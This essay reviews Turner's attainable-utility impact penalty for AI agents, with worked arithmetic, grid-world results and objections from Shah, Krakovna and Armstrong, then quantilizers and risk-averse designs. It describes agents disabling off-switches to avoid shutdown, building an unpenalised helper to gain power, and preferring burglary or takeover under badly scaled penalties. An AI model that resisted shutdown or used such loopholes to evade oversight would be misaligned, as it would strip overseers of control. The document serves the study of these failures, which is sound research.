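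Equation 3 still divides by the value of doing nothing. This value is high for a more capable agent, which loses little by idling for one step because it can achieve so much from the next step on. The larger denominator makes the penalty smaller.

Suppose an agent rises from .5 to .9 AU in one step, and that idling would have left it at .5. Its penalty is λ(.9 − .5)/.5, or .8λ. The penalty for a later rise from .9 to .99 is λ(.99 − .9)/.9, or .1λ. Without the denominators, the penalties would be .4λ and .09λ. The second is already too small relative to the first, and the denominators make it smaller still by comparison. On the hyperbolic returns curve, the second rise takes eleven times the resources of the first, so its penalty per unit of resources is one ninetieth as large.

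Very capable agents may never make jumps as large as these. Suppose the best action is worth .990 and doing nothing is worth .989. Even if the whole difference of .001 is a gain in power, the penalty for acting optimally is only .001λ/.989, or about .001λ.

Turner's third repair divides by the *disadvantage of inaction*, which is the AU the agent would lose by idling for one step instead of acting optimally:

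$$\lambda\,\frac{\left|V_a - V_\varnothing\right|}{V^*(s) - Q^*(s,\varnothing)} \qquad (4)$$

In the example, the new denominator is .990 − .989 = .001, so the penalty for acting optimally is about λ, a thousand times larger than before. For the boxed superintelligence that can escape in ten steps, with γ at .999, the total penalty for escaping rises from about .01λ under the old denominator to about 10λ under the new one.

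Turner writes that taking optimal actions instead of idling now incurs a large penalty. This is true only of optimal actions whose benefit comes later. If the difference of .001 were a paperclip made today, with no effect on tomorrow, the agent would incur no penalty. Likewise, once the factory agent has overhauled its machine, it can run the machine at full speed every day without penalty.

When doing nothing is the best action, the denominator is zero, and Turner has the agent do nothing. Denominators close to zero cause more trouble in practice because an agent has to estimate these values. If its estimate of V_a is off by .0005, the old penalty in the example changes by about .0005λ, while the new penalty changes by .5λ.

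The new denominator also makes the choice of "do nothing" action matter more. Turner thought that a randomly chosen action would be fine unless it systematically helped the agent gain AU. But Naiff and Goel's self-driving car crashes if it does nothing on a bend. If idling leaves the car with an AU of .1, ordinary steering with .89, and steering while also gaining some power with .9, then the penalty under Equation 4 is about .99λ for ordinary steering and λ for the power-seeking kind. Almost all of the penalty is therefore for not crashing. Turner recognised elsewhere that comparing each action with idling penalises a car for staying on the road, and blamed a poor choice of what counts as inaction.

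### Units of reward

An ordinary agent behaves the same way if its designers multiply every reward by a positive number c, or add a constant b to the reward at every step. A penalty ought to ignore such changes too. After both of them, any value Q becomes

$$cQ + \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

Adding a constant to every value or multiplying every value by c doesn't change Equation 4, because it divides one difference between values by another. The constant cancels within each difference, and c cancels in the division. Equation 3 divides a difference by a single value, so the constant stays in the denominator.

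With γ at .9, an extra reward of 1 per day adds 10 to every value in the factory. Under equation 3, the penalty for overhauling the machine then falls from .123λ to .076λ, though the overhaul is the same. If the reward is instead reduced by 2 per day, every value falls by 20, doing nothing is worth −3.8, and the penalty becomes a bonus of .53λ. Under equation 4, the penalty for the overhaul is 1.11λ in all three cases.

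(The constant has to continue after shutdown. If it stopped when the agent did, adding it would give the agent a new reason to stay on.)

*Conservative Agency* had already dealt with part of this problem. Turner and colleagues allow the total value of inaction as a denominator only when all auxiliary rewards are positive, and offer the penalty for some mild action as an alternative. They proved that with the second type of denominator, neither change to the auxiliary rewards affects the AUP reward, and Turner repeats the result in the 2022 thesis. The disadvantage of inaction is the same kind of difference, but it uses the best available action instead of a mild one.

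The choice of λ still depends on the units of the task reward. If the designers count paperclips instead of boxes, with a thousand clips to a box, the task reward grows a thousandfold while the ratio stays the same. The paperclip agent would then accept the penalty for the overhaul at any λ below 7,200, rather than any λ below 7.2. By Turner and colleagues' proposition, designers who multiply the task reward by c must also multiply λ by c to get the same behaviour.

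### Charging only for gains

The last repair removes the penalty for losses:

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\left(V_a - V_\varnothing,\; 0\right)}{V^*(s) - Q^*(s,\varnothing)} \qquad (5)$$

Turner gives two reasons not to penalize an agent for lowering its attainable utility (AU). First, the task reward already gives the agent an incentive to protect its ability to earn that reward. Second, a modest plan often lowers the agent's AU because it passes up opportunities that the best plan would take. The designers want modest plans, so the agent shouldn't be penalized for choosing them.

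The new denominator makes this repair much more urgent than Turner's reasons suggest. Suppose an agent is one step from a goal that yields a reward of 1 and ends the task, with γ at .996. Reaching the goal reduces its AU from 1 to 0, since nothing is left to earn. Under equation 3 the penalty for this is about λ. Equation 4 divides by the disadvantage of inaction, which is only 1 − .996 = .004, so the penalty rises to 250λ, and an agent with any sensible λ would never take the final step. Under equation 5 that step has no penalty.

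Researchers had already disagreed about whether to penalise gains, losses or both. In the tests for *Conservative Agency*, agents penalised only for losses disabled their off-switch. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), which develops a rival measure based on the states an agent can still reach, warns that penalising both gains and losses can hinder desirable changes more than penalising losses alone. Equation 5 penalises only gains, so it still discourages seeking power but no longer discourages breaking things.

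### Two rises at the same price

If the agent makes each rise in AU with one optimal step whose reward comes later, equation 5 gives a penalty of about λ both for going from .5 to .9 and for going from .9 to .99. With the old denominator, the penalty for the first rise was eight times the penalty for the second. Equation 5 is therefore a large improvement, and in this respect it meets Turner's stated aim that the penalty keep making sense when changes in AU are small.

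However, it doesn't make the penalty larger for the second rise than for the first. Turner expected the second rise to take far more power, in which case a penalty that tracked power would also be far larger.

For illustration, such a penalty could be λ times the fall in ln(1 − AU), though nobody in this debate has proposed this. The penalty would then depend on the factor by which the agent shrinks the remaining gap between its AU and 1. Going from .5 to .9 shrinks the gap fivefold, so the penalty is λ ln 5, or 1.61λ. Going from .9 to .99 shrinks it tenfold, so the penalty is λ ln 10, or 2.30λ.

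These are exactly the resources, in units of k, that the two rises require on the exponential returns curve. There, the gap 1 − u equals exp(−r/k), so its logarithm falls by 1 for every k units the agent acquires. On the hyperbolic curve, the matching penalty is λ times the rise in 1/(1 − AU), which comes to 8λ and 90λ.

The choice affects whether any λ makes the agent stop at .9. If a rise in AU counts as an equal gain in utility and each rise takes one step, the ranges are:

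| What the agent pays for | .5 → .9 | .9 → .99 | Agent stops at .9 when λ is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in AU, no denominator | .4λ | .09λ | never |
| Rise divided by the value of inaction | .8λ | .1λ | never |
| Rise divided by the disadvantage of inaction | λ | λ | .09 and .4 |
| Fall in log(1 − AU) | 1.61λ | 2.30λ | .039 and .25 |
| Rise in 1/(1 − AU) | 8λ | 90λ | .001 and .05 |

In the second row, both rises together incur a penalty of .9λ and add .49 utility, which is worthwhile when λ is below .54. The first rise alone, from .5 to .9, incurs a penalty of .8λ and adds .4 utility, which is worthwhile only when λ is below .5. As the designers lower λ, the agent therefore goes straight from .5 to .99 without settling at .9. With the disadvantage of inaction, the agent does settle at .9 for a range of λ, and the top of that range is 4.4 times the bottom. For the two penalties below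 it, the top is 6.4 and 50 times the bottom, respectively.

The last row is right only if the returns curve is hyperbolic. An agent with an exponential curve needs 1.4 times as many resources for the second rise as for the first, but the last row would penalize the second rise eleven times as much. That error is on the safe side, though it could stop harmless improvements near the top. Using the logarithm for an agent with a hyperbolic curve is dangerous. Scaling the penalty correctly therefore requires knowing the agent's returns curve.

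Designers would also have to know the best possible result. Suppose they overestimate it by 10%. They then measure the levels .5, .9 and .99 as about .45, .82 and .9, and the logarithmic penalties become 1.10λ and .60λ, so the second rise again gets the smaller penalty. If they instead underestimate it by taking the overhauled factory as the best possible result, the overhaul moves the agent from .9 to exactly 1, and the penalty for this harmless improvement is infinite. Turner's ratio in equation 5 has an advantage over the logarithm here, because it requires only the values of the actions available now.

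### A limit on what one step can cost

Turner says the penalty in equation 5 is generally no more than λ. More exactly, if an action's immediate reward is at least as high as that of doing nothing, its penalty can't exceed λ/γ, because no action has a higher value than the best one. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty has no upper limit.

A limit like this removes information that the old denominator kept. Suppose someone is about to shut the agent down, and its AU will be .1 if it does nothing and .9 if it resists. The old penalty for resisting is 8λ, but the new one is about λ, which is no more than the penalty for any other good move, however small.

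This is a serious difficulty for the buffer theorem. Turner's plan requires equation 5 to penalise catastrophic plans at least, say, ten times as much as the most impactful reasonable plan. If no step can incur a penalty much larger than λ, a catastrophic plan can reach ten times the penalty of a reasonable one only by having about ten times as many fully penalised steps, and a takeover need not have that many. The superintelligence incurs a total penalty of about 10λ for leaving its box, about the same as a factory project with ten steps of preparation.

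The penalty can exceed the limit when a step gives up reward today. Suppose the worn machine makes its daily box even when the agent is idle, but has to stop for the overhaul. Doing nothing is then worth 17.2 instead of 16.2, the disadvantage of inaction falls from 1.8 to 0.8, and the penalty for the overhaul is 2.5λ. The largest penalties therefore apply to giving up reward now for more later, which is often harmless, while the penalty for a quick seizure of power that gives up no reward today stays within the limit.

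### Paying by the step

An agent's AU rises when it gains resources, but also when a reward gets closer in time. Suppose an agent is three steps from a reward of 1, with γ at .996. If it takes a step towards the reward, its AU will be .9960, and if it idles, its AU will be .9920. The gain is .0040 and the disadvantage of inaction is also .0040, so the penalty is about λ. The penalty is about λ again for each following step until the last one, whose reward is immediate.

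A reader of the post raised this using the example of a robot that can't make a whole paperclip in one step and can only start moving its arm towards the wire. Turner agreed that equation 5 penalises an agent for moving towards its objective, and gave this as one reason for being dissatisfied with it. The equations were meant to let an agent carry out plans with roughly the resources it has, but penalise it heavily for gaining new ones.

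The total penalty also depends on how finely the designers divide time. If the agent acts twice as often, each step towards a distant reward raises its AU half as much. Under the old denominator, the penalty per step also halves, so the total barely changes. Under the new one, the gain and the disadvantage of inaction both halve, so the penalty per step stays at about λ and the total doubles. Equation 5 no longer depends on the unit of reward, but it does depend on the unit of time, so designers who sped up a robot's control loop would have to lower λ to compensate.

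Penalizing each step can push an agent towards a dangerous plan. Suppose γ is .99 and the agent can fill an order honestly in thirty days for a payment of .9, or in three days for .6 by breaking into a rival's warehouse. The payment comes on the last day, and the job then ends. Discounted to the present, the honest plan is worth .67 and the burglary .59, so an agent with no penalty works honestly. Under equation 5, each of the first 29 honest days incurs a penalty of about λ, or 25.5λ in all after discounting. The burglary incurs no penalty, because the agent's AU is already .67 and no step of the burglary raises it. Once λ exceeds about .003, the agent breaks into the warehouse, and increasing λ further won't deter it.

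If a three-day takeover worth .99 replaces the burglary, the takeover becomes the best plan and sets the agent's AU at .97. Thirty days of honest work never raise the AU above that level, so they incur no penalty, while the first two days of the takeover incur a total penalty of about 2λ. The agent works honestly whenever λ is above .15. So at a λ of .2, equation 5 prevents the takeover in this factory, although it causes the burglary in the earlier one.

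### The off-switch test

Turner reported one experiment with equation 5, in Correction, a grid world from *Conservative Agency* with about 19 states. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell, which ends the level. The level ends early if the agent doesn't disable an off-switch within the first two steps. The agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the right behaviour is to accept shutdown and leave the task unfinished.

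An agent using the original penalty, equation 1, disables the switch when λ is 1 or less. With the final version, equation 5, it does so only when λ is .125 or less, so a penalty about one-eighth as strong is enough to prevent it.

Both thresholds come from the penalty for reaching the goal, not from a penalty on disabling the switch. Under equation 1, reaching the goal ends the level and removes the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal, which incurs a penalty of about λ. The agent gets 1 − λ for finishing, so it stops trying to finish when λ is above 1. Turner and colleagues found the same limit in their other levels, where the agent never ends the episode by reaching the goal when λ is above 1.

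Turner notes that under equation 5, the agent is penalized for following the best route before it reaches the goal. Each move adds a penalty of about λ, as in the example of the distant reward. Seven moves would put the threshold at .14 and eight at .12, which fits the reported figure. An equally long walk with no off-switch would have about the same threshold, so an agent with λ slightly above it would refuse to make the walk even though it is harmless.

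The test does show that the new denominator has a large effect. By the same arithmetic, an agent penalized only for gains but with the old denominator would disable the switch at any λ up to about 30. But Correction can't show whether equation 5 leaves an agent useful, because its best outcome is an unfinished task, and an agent that always did nothing would get a perfect result.

Equation 1 is also a weak baseline for judging equation 5. When Turner and colleagues had the agent idle for several steps before comparing its attainable utilities, the agent accepted shutdown at a λ of .67. It also passed the other four levels, where it can finish the task safely. Turner's post reports no results for equation 5 on those levels, and leaves open whether equation 5 encourages mild behaviour in richer environments.

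One critic of the proposal suggested a better test, in which an agent can put a strawberry on a plate, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. Equation 5 would pass if some value of λ made the agent put the strawberry on the plate without taking over the world. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

### Scaling in later work

Later work on AUP has mostly not used equation 5. Turner and colleagues' larger experiment, in worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, kept an auxiliary goal. Overman and Bayati use no scaling term. Naiff and Goel's 2023 review presents AUP with the original denominator and a penalty on changes in both directions.

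A stricter option is to never trade impact for task reward. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an agent five values in a fixed order of priority: deference to people, keeping the off-switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and, last, a bounded task reward. The low-impact value extends AUP to agents that are uncertain about the state of the world. The weights are far enough apart that no amount of task reward can make up for a loss on a higher value, so designers don't have to find a λ that balances the task against impact.

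An agent that puts low impact strictly before its task still faces the scaling problem, because it has to judge which of two plans has the lower impact. If it scores thirty days of honest work as higher impact than a three-day burglary, strict priority makes the mistake worse, because the agent will choose the burglary however much more task reward the honest work would earn.

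## Objections to penalising an agent for its own ability to succeed

A better formula might remove equation 5's dependence on the unit of time, but in 2020 two other AI safety researchers, Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna, objected to the approach itself. They doubted that an agent can do its task well while a penalty stops it from becoming better able to do it. Krakovna, who had led the work on the rival measure based on reachable states, did not want own-reward AUP to be taken as the best version of AUP.

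### Doing a task without getting better at it

Shah argued that optimising for paperclips means acting over time so that there are eventually as many as possible, while becoming more able to optimise for them means acting now so that there can be more later. The two differ only in the immediate reward. An ordinary agent picks the action with the highest R + γV_a, where V_a is the AU it expects to have afterwards. Own-reward AUP subtracts a multiple of the same V_a, so the penalty directly opposes the task. Krakovna concluded that λ would probably switch the agent between two behaviours, maximising its reward as if there were no penalty when λ is small and doing nothing when it is large.

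Krakovna proposed the strawberry test, described earlier, to check for this. Own-reward AUP fails it if lowering λ takes the agent straight from doing nothing to putting the strawberry on the plate while taking over the world. (The strawberry comes from a puzzle of Yudkowsky's, which Naiff and Goel quote: make an AI put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular level, and do nothing else.)

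Whether Equation 5 passes this test depends on how much the two plans have in common. Suppose γ is .99 and each plan takes ten steps. On the last step the agent earns .9 for the strawberry alone, or .99 if it has also taken over.

If no step of one plan helps with the other, only the takeover incurs a penalty, as in the factory where the agent could take over in three days. The agent therefore serves the strawberry without taking over at any λ above about 0.01.

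Now suppose the first nine steps are the same for both plans, such as building a laboratory and learning cell biology, and the agent chooses between the plans only on the tenth. Both plans incur the same penalty, so taking over always scores higher. The agent takes over if λ is below about .10 and does nothing if it is above, which is the switch Krakovna predicted. This second case seems closer to real life, because anyone who can copy a strawberry cell by cell can also do many other things.

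Turner replied with the example of a factory owner who tells a manager to make a lot of paperclips this month, but threatens to fire the manager if the owner finds new capacity or upgraded machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Turner thought this was a natural idea, even if particular equations for it had faults.

Shah answered that the instruction makes sense only because the owner named the forbidden things. Shah asked whether the manager may repair a machine that breaks, buy another factory, force the workers to stay longer, use propaganda to get people to hand over their paperclips, or use a new source of steel that reduces defects. Shah also asked what it would mean to optimise for curing cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer.

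Equation 5 does settle some of these questions, but its answers are not the ones a factory owner would give. Suppose the machine, which makes one box a day, breaks down, repairing it takes a day, and γ is .9. If the agent repairs it today, tomorrow's AU is 10, and if it idles, tomorrow's AU is 9. The disadvantage of inaction is .9, so the penalty is 1.11λ, the same as for the overhaul that doubled the factory's output. Forcing the workers to stay late and finish more boxes today incurs no penalty, because the reward arrives today. Propaganda also incurs no penalty if it works by the evening, but it does if it takes until next week.

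Turner called Shah's questions good, promised to return to them, and conceded that Shah and others had given good arguments that the equations did not work as well as hoped. The idea of "no new capacity" may still be sound, but Shah's examples suggest that someone has to define what counts as capacity. AUP was attractive because it seemed to work without anyone having to define this.

### A planner that is never surprised

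In Turner's account, something has an impact on an agent when it changes how much the agent expects to attain. Shah pointed out that in a world without chance, a perfect planner's expectations never change. Before the overhaul, the factory agent expects a total of 18. Afterwards it expects 20, but this is a day later, and 20 discounted by one day is still 18. An agent that had planned from the first day to take over the planet would never register a gain, so there would be nothing to penalise.

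Turner answered that if such an agent acquired a great deal of money, people would still say it had gained power, however well it had foreseen this. Power in the everyday sense depends on the opportunities that someone of roughly human intelligence could notice and use. Shah replied that a penalty on power in this sense is a solution only in the way that "be nice" or "follow norms" is one. Power may be easier than niceness to define without mentioning people, but the objection applies again once somebody writes the definition down for a perfect planner. After a private discussion, Turner described the disputed claim as the narrow one that the concept is right, and that this is only a mild reason to expect it can be made to work for a superintelligence.

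The equations avoid the problem by comparing an action with inaction, rather than today's expectation with yesterday's, so the agent is penalised for the overhaul even if it had always planned to do it. Shah described this as comparing the agent's beliefs with the "dumber" beliefs of an agent that wastes a step.

The penalty then depends on what a wasted step does in that environment, and makes little use of the agent's knowledge of what its action will lead to. For both the last step of a takeover and disabling an off-switch, the comparison captures only a day's delay, so equation 5 gives them the same penalty as mending a machine. Comparing over a longer idle period would make the difference larger, but it would also give more weight to whatever goes wrong while the agent is idle.

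Shah thought auxiliary goals, such as making staples, dealt with perfect planners better. Because the agent isn't following the best plan for making staples, the number it could make changes even when it foresees everything. Without chance, though, that number can only fall, since no later plan can beat the best one available at the start. Auxiliary-reward AUP therefore also needs the comparison with inaction to detect gains. Shah's point still holds for the choice of what to measure, since how well an agent could pursue many unrelated goals is a much better indicator of power than how well it could pursue one. If the aim is only to stop an agent from optimising its own goal too hard, Shah would prefer a quantilizer, which is simpler and picks at random among the better plans.

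### Whose ability the penalty protects

Own-reward AUP limits the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, while people care about their ability to achieve theirs. Shah argued that the AI's goal must differ from people's, or they wouldn't need an impact penalty. Limiting the AI's ability to achieve its goal therefore protects people only if this keeps its power low in general, and if an AI with little power leaves people about as able to pursue their goals as they would be without it. Shah identified the second condition with the catastrophic convergence conjecture, and doubted the first unless the penalty is so strong that the AI does nothing.

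Krakovna also doubted the conjecture, citing a general AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory. If it accidentally lets one escape, the pandemic could kill most people. The escape doesn't make the AI better at designing viruses, so its AU doesn't rise. Own-reward AUP would penalise this AI for reading biology textbooks but not for causing the pandemic. Krakovna added that pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change do not require anyone to take over the world, and that a superintelligent AI could cause them fairly easily.

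Turner's definition of catastrophe is narrower than the everyday one. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (2020), Turner, writing as TurnTrout, distinguishes disasters for one peculiar goal from disasters for almost any goal. If an agent values only universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoe, a single tied shoe makes its goal impossible to achieve. People's goals are less easily ruined, so broken vases and local accidents don't count as catastrophes, but a pandemic that kills most people does.

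The conjecture could survive the example only because it concerns why the *best* policies for an unaligned goal are catastrophic. Turner grants that an AI could mismanage a power grid and trigger a nuclear war, but argues that agents usually have no incentive to cause such disasters. But an agent may gain from not preventing a disaster even if it gains nothing from the disaster itself. Suppose keeping the laboratory sealed takes one hour in ten. An agent rewarded for each virus gets about 11% more done if it leaves the door open, so its best policy risks a pandemic without seeking power.

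If this agent needed people to supply its laboratory, it would have a reason to close the door, because a pandemic would lower its AU. The task reward already discourages that. If the laboratory runs itself, the agent has no such reason. Auxiliary-reward AUP has a better chance of preventing the pandemic, because the deaths would change the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal that requires living people.

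In the closing post of the 2020 series, Turner gave the conjecture a probability of 70% and mentioned Krakovna's contrary intuitions in a footnote. Turner was 85% confident that the idea behind AUP prevents catastrophe if the conjecture is true, which implies a probability of about 60% for both. Turner put the chance that own-reward penalties work better than auxiliary ones for superhuman agents at 65%, and the chance that any simple formula prevents catastrophe at 25%.

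A penalty on an agent's power also restricts agents that would have used that power well. Turner accepted that an AI needs power to stop other, dangerous AIs from emerging, and that AUP probably wouldn't let it do so.

### The helper

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2017 proposal for low-impact AI, found a way for an agent to gain power through a second agent without being penalised. His *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) collects the examples. The penalty applies to the agent's own actions, compared with doing nothing. Suppose the paperclip agent builds a helper that has the same goal and no penalty. The agent can then idle forever, which never incurs a penalty, while the helper makes the paperclips and takes everyone's steel.

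Turner had expected the penalty to apply when an agent built such a powerful helper, since finishing the helper sooner would mean more paperclips. Armstrong replied that the agent could design the helper so that a delay makes no difference, an idea Turner credits to a commenter called Ofer. Suppose the agent can finish the helper on day 10. If the helper is ready on time, it spends day 11 restraining the agent and starts making paperclips on day 12. If it is a day late, it skips the restraint and still starts on day 12. At every step, the agent expects the same number of paperclips whether it continues building or pauses, so the measured gain is zero.

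Armstrong traced the failure to the agent's power over its own future choices. AU is the most that an agent can get with the actions open to it, so an agent that can restrict those actions can set its AU where it likes. As Naiff and Goel summarise the general result, an agent can use a helper to get round a rule against gaining ability, because what the helper can do doesn't count as something the agent can do, but it can't use one to get round a rule against losing ability. Stopping an agent from seeking power takes a rule against gaining ability. The helper could also be a person whom the agent persuades to do its bidding. Armstrong and Levinstein's own measure is less exposed, because it is based on how the world differs from one where the AI never ran, whoever made the changes.

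Turner broadly agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis but did not think it made AUP unworkable. Critics had called earlier problems fatal, but those had turned out to be design choices that Turner could fix. Turner conceded that no fix had yet solved this problem, which was some evidence that it was harder. Going back to auxiliary goals would not solve it, because that version makes the same comparison with inaction.

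### Results for the auxiliary-reward version

The experiments give a much better impression of AUP than these arguments do, but nearly all of them used auxiliary goals. *Conservative Agency*, which Turner's thesis reprints, tested agents on five small grids. Each grid tempts or provokes the agent into one kind of harm:

- wedging a crate in a corner
- bumping into a person
- disabling an off-switch
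- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back to be destroyed
- blocking a pallet on its way to a person

The agents earned 1 for completing the task. Doing the harm took 2 off a score they could not see. The AUP agents had 30 random auxiliary goals and a λ of 0.67. An agent passed if it finished the task without doing the harm, except on the off-switch grid, where it passed if it accepted shutdown.

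| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, idling for several steps before comparing | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| AUP, comparing one step ahead | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, comparing with the starting state | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, comparing with never having acted | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
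| AUP, penalising only losses | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |

Turner and colleagues were surprised by how little the auxiliary goals had to resemble what people wanted. Five random goals were enough for the version that compares one step ahead.

The 2020 experiments used SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns reward by building grey patterns or removing red ones. It gets nothing for leaving the fragile green patterns alone, and the researchers scored its side effects by how much it disturbed them. The AUP agent had one auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration without being told about green cells. Compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, it did as follows:

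| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | about the same |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A simpler agent, penalised for any change from the starting state, protected the green cells better on the second and third tasks. On the fourth, where the world changes by itself, it usually earned no reward. AUP had the advantage of working to some degree on every task, but its results depended on the penalty weight λ, and at high values the AUP agent stopped moving. Turner and colleagues raised λ from .001 to .1 during training, so the experiment doesn't test Turner's plan of starting with a strict penalty and slowly loosening it.

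These results don't carry over to own-reward AUP because its penalty is unrelated to crates or green cells. An agent that destroys a green pattern is exactly as able to remove red ones as before. Even if the loss reduced its ability, equation 5 penalises only gains. On the crate grid, the detour round the crate takes longer and incurs at least as much penalty as the direct route, so the agent has no reason to take it. The only reported test of own-reward AUP is the off-switch grid, which an agent can pass by doing nothing.

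Krakovna therefore thought it misleading for a post about "scaling" AUP to present the own-reward version as an extension of the earlier successes, and objected that this version cannot avoid side effects even in principle. Turner agreed that it would do badly on SafeLife, but said that the posts distinguished the two versions. He thought a sufficiently intelligent system would avoid breaking vases anyway, because it would get into trouble for breaking them, as long as people kept their power over it. He considered preventing the system from taking that power the first problem to solve. Krakovna called it "cold comfort" that an agent doesn't seek power if it destroys every green pattern and nobody can make new ones.

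### What Turner and Krakovna concluded

Even in 2020, Turner did not think impact penalties would be enough if people could build powerful AI without knowing how to align it. The first developer to set the penalty too low or drop it could cause the catastrophe that everyone else had avoided.

In 2022, after finishing the doctorate, Turner wrote that AUP is "pointless" for aligning AI of general, human-level ability, and regretted not having stopped work on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier. Turner had become hopeful about a different approach, and suspected that this made it easier to admit having had little hope for AUP. The statement is good evidence of how AUP's inventor had come to see the method, but no new counterexample prompted it, and it adds no argument to those of Shah, Krakovna and Armstrong.

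Krakovna replied that impact measures had not been very useful for alignment, except in clearing up confusion, and that she too had moved on. She defended the research on power-seeking, saying that it might help people build systems that seek little power and that the formal paper had helped her convince machine learning researchers that the problem was real.

Turner's October 2024 review of this work gives a reason based more on how AI developed. In 2018 Turner had expected advanced AI to come from agents trained in simulated games, but it came from models that learn people's concepts along with language. A robot run by such a model would be unlikely to take "clean the room" so literally that it smashed vases to finish sooner, though it might break some by misjudging its movements. Turner thought AUP might one day help train language-model agents to check with people before taking high-impact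 actions, or that simply asking them to check might be enough. In Overman and Bayati's 2026 experiments, a penalty based on AUP restrained a language model in text games, which is a step towards the first approach.

Turner's later objection to treating reward as a trained system's goal applies to the whole debate. In a note added to the February 2020 post, Turner compares reward to a learning rate for each training example, because it affects how strongly training reinforces what the system has just done. The system may end up pursuing something other than reward. On this view, subtracting a penalty from the reward changes which habits training strengthens, but doesn't ensure that the system weighs the penalty when it plans. Turner fantasises about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, in case it misleads people into using optimal policies to forecast what trained systems will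 do.

If Turner is right about reward, the objections apply less strongly to trained systems, because Armstrong's helper and Shah's perfect planner both assume an agent that maximises its penalised reward. The buffer theorem makes the same assumption, so it can't guarantee anything about a system that maximises something else. The objections and the theorem still apply to agents that explicitly score each plan and subtract a penalty before choosing.

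## Limiting the goal itself: caps, quantilizers and risk aversion

Designers could shape the agent's goal so that the last few per cent are not worth pursuing, instead of adding a penalty. If the factory agent's goal gives no credit for extra paperclips once it has filled its order, the agent has no reason to take anyone's steel to make them, and designers don't have to measure its power or choose a scaling term.

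### Why a cap isn't enough

Armstrong and Levinstein combined their easily reached limit on task utility with an impact penalty, because the limit alone doesn't stop a maximiser from taking extreme precautions. Suppose the factory agent gets a utility of 1 if a thousand boxes reach the customer by Friday, and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then the probability that the order arrives, and there is nearly always some way to raise that. Ordinary care might raise it to .99. Guarding the road, buying a spare factory and recounting the boxes all week might raise it to .999. The gain is only .009, but if the agent's utility function doesn't penalise these precautions, it will take all of them.

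The cap changes the agent's goal from making more paperclips to being more certain that it has made enough, and certainty is among the goals whose last step can take the most resources. Designers could lower the agent's utility for each unit of resources it uses. If the reduction is .001 per unit, the agent will use at most 9 units to raise its certainty from .99 to .999. But this is another impact penalty, and someone has to define what counts as a resource.

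*Satisficing* is another way out. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold, such as .99. It has no reason to prefer .999 to .99, but it has no reason to prefer .99 either, so a plan that seizes the roads is as acceptable as one that doesn't. The satisficer might even build a maximiser to do the job for it, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) points out, since maximising is a very effective way of passing a threshold. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.)

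### Choosing at random among good plans

That announcement mainly describes the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed as a safer kind of satisficer. It starts from a *base distribution*, a set of possible actions weighted by, for example, how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked actions that make up a fraction q of the total weight, and picks one of those at random with probability proportional to its weight.

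With q at .1, the quantilizer discards nine tenths of the probability, so each action it keeps becomes ten times as likely as before. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution, even if every harmful action is in the top tenth. With q at .01, the limit is a hundred times. Harm is defined here as zero or more, so good results can't cancel bad ones. Taylor proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those with this kind of guarantee.

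Suppose the utilities of ordinary actions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The best fraction q then has an average utility of 1 − q/2:

| q | Average utility | Expected harm, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .5 | 1 × ordinary |
| .2 | .9 | 5 × ordinary |
| .1 | .95 | 10 × ordinary |
| .02 | .99 | 50 × ordinary |
| .01 | .995 | 100 × ordinary |

Going from q = .1 to q = .01 adds only .045 to average utility, but raises the limit on harm from 10 to 100 times the ordinary level. For Turner's two steps, the limit rises by 4 as average utility goes from .5 to .9, and by 45 as it goes from .9 to .99. The ratio, about eleven to one, is the same as on the hyperbolic returns curve. The table gives only the most harm that could result, not the resources the last step takes. But the designers can see how much the limit on harm rises for the last few per cent of utility, and can decide to forgo that gain.

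The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If one in a million of the actions people would take in the agent's place is catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes a catastrophic action at most once in 100,000 choices. The same bound also limits the quantilizer's usefulness. If only one person in a million would think of a particular cure for a disease, the quantilizer will find it at most once in 100,000 choices.

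Repetition is a more serious problem. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave badly in repeated games, and one reason is that the factor of ten can apply again at every step. If a takeover requires six steps and a person has a one-in-ten chance of taking each one, a person would complete all six about once in a million times. A quantilizer that makes six separate choices with q at .1 would complete them every time, if the actions the takeover needs have the highest utility at each step. If the quantilizer instead chooses a whole plan at once, a takeover is again at most ten times as likely as it would be from a person, but the designers then need a base distribution over whole plans.

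A satisficer might build a maximiser to do its work. A quantilizer would do this at most 1/q times as often as people would, which limits the risk if people would rarely do it. Armstrong's unpenalised helper is the same kind of case.

### Buying off a risk-averse AI

Forethought's 2026 proposal would have AIs choose their best plan, unlike quantilizers, but would change what they maximise. Developers would train AIs to be *risk-averse* in resources, meaning that each further dollar or hour of computing time is worth less to them than the one before. Developers would then pay the AIs to cooperate. The recommended utility function is the exponential returns curve, u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth, including the present value of its expected pay. With a larger α, the value of extra money to the AI falls faster.

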